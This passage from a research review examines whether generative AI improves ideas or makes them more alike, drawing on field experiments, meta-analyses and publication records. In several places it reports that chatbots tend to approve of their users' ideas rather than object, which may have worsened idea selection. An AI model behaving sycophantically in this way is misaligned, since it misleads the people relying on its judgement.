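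Length may also have influenced the ratings, since proposals written with AI were more than twice as long. The researchers found no relationship between length and quality among people without AI, which suggests that the evaluators did not simply reward longer texts. However, few of those people are likely to have written 900 words, so this check is weak evidence about texts of that length. The five initial ideas are stronger evidence, because they were also better with AI before anyone had developed them into proposals. Having a model rewrite the unaided proposals in its own style, as Terwiesch and colleagues did with students' ideas, would separate the ideas from the writing more cleanly.

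Among people who rarely develop new products, AI helped more than a colleague did. Individuals with AI scored 0.32 SD higher than individuals without AI, while pairs without AI scored only 0.02 SD higher. Among people who regularly develop products, both helped, with gains of 0.43 SD from AI and 0.31 SD from a colleague. The estimate for inexperienced pairs is imprecise because that group was small, but such a low gain would make sense if two inexperienced people have little to teach each other.

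Enthusiasm, energy and excitement also rose by 0.46 SD more among people working alone with AI, and by 0.64 SD more among pairs with AI, than among people working alone without it. But people who used AI were 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to reach the top tenth. These professionals seem to have underrated their results, perhaps because they gave the chatbot much of the credit, whereas members of brainstorming groups tend to overrate theirs.

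### Choosing one idea out of five

The researchers used Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich's framework to find out which step AI had helped with. Everyone had to write exactly five ideas, so AI could not help by increasing the number of ideas.

The five ideas in each set were better on average with AI, but the gap between the best and the worst was about the same in all four conditions. Pairs without AI then chose their highest-rated idea about 50 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent for people with AI. Both rates are well above the 20 percent expected from choosing at random, whereas the student groups in earlier experiments did little better than chance. The 13-point difference is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but the true difference could be much smaller.

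The ideas that people with AI chose were still better on average, because the higher average quality of their ideas outweighed their poorer selection. As an invented example, suppose a pair without AI has ideas that score 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and a pair with AI has ideas that score 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. If the first pair picks its best idea half the time and otherwise picks one of the others at random, its chosen idea scores 5.75 on average. If the second pair picks its best idea only 37 percent of the time, its chosen idea scores 6.43 on average. AI raises the score of every idea by one point, but raises the average score of the chosen idea by only about two thirds of a point.

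Lakhani and coauthors offer several reasons why people with AI may have chosen less well. A chatbot tends to approve of what its user suggests, whereas a colleague is more likely to object. People may also understand an idea less well when they didn't think of it themselves. The experiment didn't test either explanation, although the first fits the concern that AI displaces disagreement. Or people may have asked the chatbot to choose for them. One suggested prompt told it to select and rank the ten best ideas, but only 38 percent of participants with AI used any of the suggested prompts, and the researchers note that people may not have used AI to choose ideas at all.

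### Quality can vary while content does not

The researchers conclude that AI improves ideas without narrowing the variation in quality that produces exceptional ones. They base this on the gap between the best and worst of the five ideas from each person or pair. But P&G compares proposals from many people, and the spread between people's proposals was not preserved as well.

If AI had raised the average quality of proposals from people working alone by 0.37 SD and changed nothing else, the share reaching the top tenth should have risen from 5.8 percent to about 11.5 percent. It rose to only 7.7 percent. The published standard errors also imply that, among people working alone, quality varied about 15 percent less with AI than without it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. By the formula for the best idea, this would cancel the benefit of the higher average in a contest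 with about 100 entries. Quality did not vary less among pairs with AI, which may be why so many of their proposals reached the top tenth.

Even if the spread of quality stayed the same, the variety of the ideas could change. Two employees might each propose a candle holder, a terrarium, a coin bank, a phone speaker and a paperweight, which evaluators rate from 3 to 7. If the employees had instead proposed ten different products with the same ratings, the gap between best and worst would be identical, but the jar company would have twice as many products to consider.

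The evaluators also rated how technical each proposal was, from 1 to 7. Without AI, R&D specialists working alone tended to write technical proposals and commercial staff market-oriented ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. The researchers present this as AI breaking down the barriers between departments, and it is probably an advantage for an employee who has no colleague from the other department.

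Whether P&G lost variety in its proposals depends on how the difference between the two groups disappeared. If both groups moved to the middle of the scale, the company lost its most technical and most commercial proposals. If both spread out over the whole scale, it kept the full range. The two groups' averages would be equal either way. The researchers favour the second interpretation because people with AI wrote a mix of proposals across the scale.

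Proposals from pairs without AI also seemed to split into a technical and a commercial group, perhaps because one partner dominated, while proposals from pairs with AI did not. The evidence for a split is slight, because pairs without AI scored 0.564 on a coefficient that equals 0.555 when proposals are spread evenly over the scale and is usually higher when they form two groups. Pairs with AI scored 0.482.

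Two equally technical proposals can be entirely different in content. In the working paper, Lakhani and coauthors compared the proposals' meaning by computing an embedding of each one and its distance from the average proposal in the same condition. Proposals written with AI were noticeably closer together than those written without it, whether people worked alone or in pairs. The published article mentions this greater similarity in an endnote and leaves its consequences to future research.

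Part of this homogenization may come from length and style, because two 900-word proposals on the same problem have more room to overlap, and the chatbot phrases things in similar ways. The comparison also covers only the finished proposals, so it can't show whether AI made each pair's five ideas more or less varied. Those ideas may have been more varied with AI even if different pairs wrote similar proposals.

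The result is more striking because several of the suggested prompts aimed at variety. One was to have the chatbot write 20 short titles, make them bolder and more different from each other, and only then describe the products. Nearly the same instruction almost doubled the number of combinations GPT-4o covered in the experiment by Deng and colleagues. Another prompt had the chatbot draw random constraints, such as making the product suit an astronaut or appeal to a child. Most people did not use the suggested prompts, so the field experiment can't show whether the prompts would have kept the proposals different.

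### How much of the text the AI wrote

The researchers also counted how many sentences in each proposal came almost word for word from the chatbot, excluding any that people had typed into their prompts. For many people and pairs, the chatbot had written more than three quarters of the proposal. A smaller but sizeable group kept none of its sentences, apparently because they used it to find or check ideas and did the writing themselves.

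People who kept a lot of AI text were not necessarily passive. Those whose proposals consisted entirely of AI sentences had sent an average of 23.9 prompts, compared with 18.7 among everyone who kept at least some AI text. Lakhani and coauthors take this as a sign of extensive work with the tool. But a prompt explaining what mothers in a focus group disliked counts the same as one asking for a shorter second paragraph, so judging how much people contributed would require reading the prompts.

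The working paper also argues that people shaped the result. The researchers gave GPT-4o the same problems repeatedly, without any follow-up, and its answers were much more alike than the proposals people had written with AI. People therefore did more than copy the chatbot's first answer. However, a model repeats itself most when it gets identical prompts in separate sessions, so this was an easy standard to beat. People could have made their proposals more varied by wording their prompts differently, without adding any knowledge of their own.

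A fairer test would give GPT-4o a different persona in each session, based on the job and experience of a real participant. If those answers were as varied as the proposals written with AI, the employees' ideas would have added little variety. Clearly more varied proposals would mean that the employees had contributed something the model could not produce from their jobs and experience alone.

### People and AI agents making advertisements

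In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025), the AI was an agent that could use the same software as its human partner, whereas the P&G chatbot only responded to questions. In October 2024, Ju and Aral recruited 2,234 people in the United States through Prolific and gave them 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as they could for a think tank. Of these, 976 worked with another person and 1,258 with GPT-4o.

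Partners shared a chat window and a canvas for an ad's headline, text and image. The AI could send messages, edit the text, and choose a stock image or generate a new one, but only its human partner could submit the ad. Every ten seconds, the software prompted the AI to act or wait. Ju and Aral told the AI to pretend to be human and didn't tell participants what kind of partner they had, but 94.5 percent of the people with an AI partner recognised that it was an AI.

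In Ju and Aral's experiment, a person with an AI partner submitted 5.8 ads on average, while two people working together submitted 7.6, or 3.8 each. Ju and Aral therefore report that AI raised output per worker by 50 percent. But nobody worked alone, so they acknowledge that they can't say how much the AI itself contributed. Some of the gain may have come from not having to coordinate with another person.

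About 1,200 other people rated the ads on seven-point scales. Ads made with the AI scored 0.33 points higher for text and 0.13 points lower for images than ads made without it, and raters were equally likely to say they would click on either kind. Teams with and without the AI had the same image generator, so the lower image scores probably came from how the AI chose and described images. Ju and Aral point out that the model's training had not prepared it to judge how appealing an image is.

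The researchers tested about 2,000 of the ads on the platform X in January and February 2025. Users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. Ads from the two kinds of team did about equally well overall. Better text led to slightly more clicks and better images lowered the cost per click, so the AI's strength in text and weakness in images roughly offset each other.

These effects were also very small. Each additional point for text quality went with a click rate 0.007 percentage points higher, compared with an overall rate of about 0.15 percent. The AI's 0.33-point advantage in text would therefore bring about one more click for every 43,000 times an ad appeared. Its disadvantage in images would raise the cost of a click by about four cents. Raters' scores do predict ad performance to some extent, but a statistically clear difference in ratings can be worth very little to an advertiser.

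### Whether the advertisements became more alike

Ju and Aral also measured diversity in the October 2026 version of their paper. They computed an embedding of each ad's text and its distance from the average ad of the same kind of team. The distance was 0.094 lower for people working with the AI, against a baseline of about 0.30 in the statistical model, so ads made with the AI were considerably more alike. As at P&G, the pool came from many people, and the result shows homogenization across them, but it doesn't separate this from the same person writing similar ads.

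The size of the diversity gap is uncertain because the teams did not always finish their ads. People with an AI partner were 15 to 17 percentage points more likely to fill in the headline, the main text and the description. An ad with only a headline will probably be unusual by this measure even if its message is unoriginal, so unfinished ads may have made the human teams look more diverse than they were. The measure also ignores images. The human teams made better images, so theirs might also have been more varied, or both kinds of team might have drawn on the same seven stock pictures.

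The researchers link the loss of diversity to delegation, which they measure as the share of the text that a participant left to the partner. People left 58 percent of the text to the AI, and those who left more to it produced ads that were rated higher but were more typical. The researchers estimate that leaving all of the text to the AI, rather than none, is associated with a drop of 0.083 in diversity. Leaving 58 percent to it would therefore account for a drop of about 0.05, roughly half of the total loss. Some of the rest may be due to anchoring, if people's own text resembled what the AI had suggested, and to unfinished ads in the human teams.

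This estimate comes from comparing people who chose to delegate different amounts, so it doesn't show that delegating caused the similarity. People with few ideas might delegate more to the AI, but they might have written typical ads without it too. Ju and Aral advise letting people brainstorm without AI before they start production. They did not test this advice, but it is consistent with experiments in which people wrote their own ideas first.

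The abstract also claims that people who mostly discussed the task with their AI partner showed no loss of diversity. The results don't support this, because the loss did not differ significantly between people who talked more about the task and people who talked less. The paper later suggests that friendly conversation goes with more diverse ads, but that relationship was not significant either. Discussing the task was associated with more ads and higher ratings, so it may still be good advice.

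### The AI's personality and its willingness to object

*Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025) analyses what appear to be the same 1,258 people and their AI partners. Each AI's prompt set it randomly to high or low on each of five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers also measured these traits in the participants.

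If this is the same experiment, the ads became more alike even though the AI had up to 32 personalities. The personas that worked best for Deng and colleagues had occupations and life stories, whereas a trait such as extraversion may change how a model talks without changing its ideas. A company that wants different ideas from different teams would probably do better to tell one team's chatbot that it is a retired nurse than to tell it to be outgoing.

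Personality affected the quality of the ads. The three combinations of human and AI personality with the largest effects all lowered the combined rating, by between 0.26 and 0.39 SD. The worst was an extraverted person with a conscientious AI. The researchers had a language model classify the messages. In all three combinations, the AI had questioned its partner slightly less, and followed instructions slightly more, than an AI set low on the same trait.

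Ju and Aral suggest that the compliance may have lowered the quality. This fits the idea that P&G's employees chose less well because their chatbot approved of too much, but neither experiment varied how often the AI objected. The differences in the messages were small, and a conscientious AI could have harmed the ads in other ways, such as by writing duller text. The prompts also told every AI to consult its partner before doing anything, which would have limited how much even the most disagreeable one could act against its partner's wishes.

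## Pooled results and records of use

Each experiment on AI and ideation has its own task, chatbot and participants, so any single result could depend on those choices. Meta-analyses average over some of these differences. Publication records show what whole fields of science have written about since OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the meta-analyses, AI narrows pools of ideas, though almost entirely for people working alone. The publication records give conflicting results.

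### Averages across experiments

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covers 28 studies with 8,214 participants, drawn from a search of three databases up to May 2025. Across 12 of these studies, people with AI did 0.27 SD better on creative tasks than people without it. Across four studies, the ideas of people with AI were 0.86 SD less diverse. Models working alone did about as well as people working alone.

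The results behind these averages vary a great deal. For both performance and diversity, about 94 percent of the variation between results is beyond what chance would explain. The estimated spread of the true effects on performance is about 0.57 SD. If the true effects follow a bell curve, AI would lower creative performance in about a third of settings like the ones studied and raise diversity in about one in 16. Leaving out certain results also makes the average gain in performance statistically indistinguishable from zero.

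Holzner and colleagues found larger gains for laypeople, for GPT-3.5 and for product ideas. These may be a single finding, because Lee and Chung's experiments, which used GPT-3.5 and laypeople and included product ideas, supply six of the 21 results on performance and six of the seven for laypeople. The larger gains for GPT-3.5 are therefore not good evidence that older models help more.

The diversity figure has a weaker basis. Its four studies are Doshi and Hauser's experiment with stories, Chen and Chan's with advertisements, one on research proposals, and one that seems to compare people's short stories with stories from 60 models. If so, nobody in that last study used AI as a helper. Holzner and colleagues included the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, in which seeing AI ideas made people's ideas more diverse, only in their comparison of people with models, so the best-known contrary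 result doesn't affect the diversity average. Dropping the most extreme of the six diversity results reduces the loss to 0.66 SD, which is still clearly different from zero.

Two later meta-analyses drew on more studies.

| Meta-analysis | Effect of AI on creative performance | Effect of AI on diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Holzner and colleagues | +0.27 SD (12 studies) | −0.86 SD (4 studies) |
| *Uneven Gains* | +0.54 SD (44 studies) | Not measured |
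| de Rooij and Biskjaer | Not measured | −0.33 SD (19 studies) |

*Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* reports bigger gains for non-experts than for experts. It also reports signs of publication bias, meaning studies with disappointing results may have stayed unpublished, so the 0.54 SD estimate is probably too high.

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results on whether AI makes different people's work more alike. The average effect, which *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026) gives as 0.33 SD, survived their checks for publication bias. It was stronger when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than when they listed uses for an object. This is bad news for companies, whose problems are usually of the defined kind. On a bell curve, the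 typical similarity score with AI would be higher than about 63 percent of the scores without it, or 81 percent if the effect were 0.86 SD. The smaller estimate is more trustworthy, because it comes from almost five times as many studies.

None of the four studies behind Holzner and colleagues' diversity figure had people develop ideas by talking in a group, and the same seems to be true of the 12 studies of performance. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer required the studies they included to compare people using AI with people working alone. Taken literally, that rule excludes any experiment that compares a team with the same kind of team plus a model. Maier and colleagues point out that most of the earlier experiments also let people send the model only one prompt. The averages therefore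 describe one person's brief use of a chatbot rather than an AI member's participation in a meeting.

### Scientists rating ideas based on their own papers

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts rate AI hypotheses about puzzles from the experts' own papers. They invited the researchers behind 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. For each paper, a model extracted the puzzle, and software removed passages that gave away the scientists' own hypotheses. Then 26 models proposed answers. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

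Nineteen of the models answered directly. The other seven were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. When working on the same paper, the 19 non-reasoning models proposed the most similar hypotheses. The reasoning models' hypotheses were more varied, and their diversity did not differ significantly from that of the scientists' hypotheses.

That is a better result for models than Deng and colleagues found with fitness products, where two models from 2026 covered fewer combinations than GPT-4o unless given special instructions. The tasks may explain the difference. A detailed puzzle from a biology paper gives a model much more to reason about than a request for any fitness product, and a company's problem could resemble either.

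The models did neglect one kind of idea, the hypothesis that an expected effect is absent. Scientists proposed such a hypothesis in only 0.8 percent of papers, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6 percent of the cases where scientists had proposed one, no model did. A measure based on embeddings could miss this gap, because "the drug lowers blood pressure" and "the drug has no effect on blood pressure" share most of their words. In a jar company, the equivalent might be the suggestion that customers don't want a new use for jars.

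The scientists' preferences could narrow the pool further. Their willingness to pursue a hypothesis rose by 0.31 points for each extra point they gave its likelihood of being true, but by only 0.12 for each extra point they gave its novelty. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own work. Bao and colleagues suggest that a field could therefore narrow even if its models generate varied ideas, because people pick the familiar ones. This fits the older finding that brainstorming groups prefer feasible ideas to original ones. But the scientists only stated what they would pursue, and they knew the hypotheses came from AI.

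### Breadth in the published record

Bao and colleagues then looked for contraction in 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science, published between 2010 and 2025. They embedded each paper's title and abstract, then calculated each field's center (the average embedding) and radius (the average distance from that center) for every year. After 2022, the centers of both fields moved away from their 2010 positions faster than before. The radius of medicine grew briefly and then shrank. The abstract mentions contraction in general terms, but the detailed results describe it only for medicine. Bao and colleagues call their measures coarse and their analysis descriptive.

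Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, reached a different conclusion from the full texts of 2.5 million papers published between 2015 and 2025. They drew random pairs of papers from each year and measured how little the two papers' scientific terms overlapped. Diversity stayed constant in physics and mathematics. It fell steadily in computer science, probably because researchers were converging on deep learning, but the decline began long before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after 2021.

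In the health and life sciences, diversity seemed to fall sharply after 2022, but most of the decline disappeared once Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 boilerplate phrases. These came from journals' new requirements for similar statements about licensing, data and each author's contribution.

Bao and colleagues used only titles and abstracts, so boilerplate can't explain the contraction they found in medicine. Their result may still be compatible with that of Bekkerman and colleagues, whose measure might not detect a modest narrowing of topics. Two random papers share so few terms that the measure is always close to its maximum.

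*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't, among 41.3 million natural science papers published since 1980. Papers that used AI covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics, and the scientists who built on them engaged less with each other's work. However, "AI" in this study mostly means machine learning for analysing data, such as software that classifies images. Hao and colleagues found that scientists used it mainly where data were plentiful, which would narrow their topics even if no model suggested an idea. The study also isn't independent support for Bao and colleagues, because James Evans worked on both studies and both measure breadth in much the same way.

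### What before-and-after records can show

Unlike experiments, publication records cover millions of papers over many years, and the people who wrote them had careers at stake. But nobody assigned AI to scientists at random, so researchers have to guess what a field would have looked like without AI.

The simplest method is to assume that nothing else changed, but anyone who compared computer science in 2021 and 2025 this way would blame ChatGPT for a decline that was already under way in 2015. Extending the earlier trend is better, but it fails if something else happened at the same time. For example, biomedical research was recovering from the pandemic in 2023, and Bekkerman and colleagues think this explains a jump in the number of papers that might otherwise look like an effect of AI.

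*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) compares scientists on three preprint servers who began using AI with those who had not. After they adopted a model, they published 36 to 60 percent more than non-adopters, cited 11.9 percent more books, and cited slightly newer work. The comparison accounts for changes that affected everyone, such as the pandemic, but not for the reasons a particular scientist adopted a model when she did. For example, someone with several half-written papers might start using a chatbot to finish them, and would have published more that year anyway.

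*Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) reports that after 2022, abstracts by first authors in countries where English isn't the dominant language lost some of their lead in novelty over other abstracts. These authors might use AI more to polish their English, which would make their abstracts more standard, but the study had no data on AI use. It also scored papers only against others from the same year, so it can't show whether the field as a whole became less novel.

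Even a perfect record would leave out most ideation, because a published paper contains only an idea that somebody chose, carried out and got past reviewers. If published topics narrow, scientists may be having fewer ideas or pursuing fewer of the ideas they have, and a company would need a different remedy for each.

### How length changes a diversity score

Many of these findings depend on software that scores how similar texts are, and longer texts can score as more similar even if the ideas are the same. For example, on a simple measure that counts shared words, "candle holder" and "herb planter" have a cosine similarity of 0 because they have no words in common. If a chatbot expands them to "a glass jar candle holder for the home" and "a glass jar herb planter for the home", the two phrases share six of their eight words, and the similarity rises to 6/8, or 0.75.

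Some embeddings have a weakness similar to that of word counts. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. They measured the average similarity of the comments at each length with three embedding models.

| Embedding model | First 10 words | First 150 words |
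|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| mpnet | Between 0.125 and 0.151 at every length, with no steady rise | |

With BGE, the distance between comments falls 29 percent, from 0.548 to 0.388, although the same people are writing about the same things. BGE was trained to judge whether sentences are similar, so choosing a model made for the purpose is not enough to prevent this drop.

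A change in comment length explains Liu's earlier finding, made with DeBERTa, that conservatives' comments in political discussions on Reddit became more alike after ChatGPT's release. Their comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. Shorter comments look less alike, so similarity fell until 2022 and then levelled off, which appeared as a rise in the statistical model.

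To check this, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length. The replacements had nothing to do with the original topics, dates or authors, yet they reproduced 81 percent of the difference between conservatives and liberals. Random replacement also fully reproduced an apparent homogenization of technical answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The test needs no new data and would be a useful check on the contraction that Bao and colleagues found in medicine.

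A common correction is to subtract the average embedding from every text and rescale the results. Liu and Shu found that this could reverse a real effect when they applied it to Doshi and Hauser's stories. Liu and Shu prefer to compare texts only with others of similar length.

Length can exaggerate homogenization, and among the ideation experiments the one at P&G is especially vulnerable to this, because proposals written with AI were more than twice as long as the others, although Liu and Shu did not test texts of that length. Doshi and Hauser's experiment is less vulnerable because every writer had to produce eight sentences. The comparison by Terwiesch and colleagues is also less vulnerable, because most of the gap between GPT-4 and students remained after a model had rewritten all the ideas in one style. Length also can't explain why nine strangers all named a toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

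### Choosing a measure of distance

Findings are more consistent on the direction of the effect than on its size. In the five datasets that Terwiesch and colleagues analysed, people's ideas were more varied than those of GPT models on every measure of diversity, but the gap ranged from 0.38 to 5.54 SD.

Part of such a range can come from how researchers calculate the standard deviation. Suppose AI raises the average similarity of a pool of ideas by 0.05. Similarity varies widely between individual pairs of ideas, perhaps with an SD of 0.10, which makes the effect 0.5 SD. If a researcher first averages each idea's similarity to all the others, the extremes cancel out and the SD might be only 0.02, which makes the same change an effect of 2.5 SD. A meta-analysis that combines both kinds of figure averages numbers on different scales, which is another reason to doubt that AI lowers diversity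 by exactly 0.86 SD or 0.33 SD.

### Scorers and raters that favour AI text

Length can also inflate originality scores, so a chatbot that only made people's ideas wordier could appear to make each idea more original and the pool less diverse, the pattern many experiments report.

*The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) compared human and automatic ratings of 4,813 uses for a shoe or a fork, which came from 81 students and 81 separate sessions with ChatGPT-4o. Two trained people rated all the uses without knowing where they came from. Three automatic scorers also rated them: OCSAI and CLAUS, both trained on human ratings, and GPT-4o itself. The table gives average scores on a scale of 1 to 5, with the students split into a more creative and a less creative half according to each rater's scores.

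| Rater | ChatGPT-4o's ideas | Less creative students | More creative students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 1.99 | 1.96 | 2.11 |
| OCSAI | 2.87 | 2.62 | 2.70 |
| CLAUS | 3.31 | 2.96 | 3.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.49 | 2.37 | 3.07 |

The trained raters placed ChatGPT between the two halves of the students, while all three automatic scorers placed it first. ChatGPT's advantage in the automatic scores disappeared when Domanti and colleagues reduced every answer to its core idea. They followed Arora and colleagues, who had, for example, kept "portable Zen garden" from one answer and deleted the instructions for filling a shoe with sand and pebbles. Lai and coauthors likewise found that the originality advantage of pairs with a chatbot disappeared when they corrected for length.

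Length may not be the whole explanation. In the study by Arora and colleagues, OCSAI still gave higher scores to AI ideas after the trimming. *The creative psychometric item generator* (2024) reports that length and originality scores correlated only weakly among answers written by models, mostly below 0.3. The human ratings are also an imperfect standard, because the raters gave nearly every idea about 2 out of 5.

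Using a model as the judge is riskier still. Bao and colleagues had two models rate the novelty of scientists' hypotheses and AI hypotheses on a nine-point scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses 6.67 and the scientists' 4.36, and DeepSeek-R1 also rated the AI hypotheses as more novel. Automatic novelty measures, including semantic distance, did little better than chance at predicting which of two hypotheses a scientist would find more novel.

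People can also mistake good prose for good ideas. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) warns that sentence structure and length can sway human raters. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* suggests this could also be a problem outside the laboratory. It found that more complex writing went with higher quality among papers written without AI, but with lower quality among papers written with AI. Managers may therefore need to stop taking a well-written proposal as a sign of careful thought.
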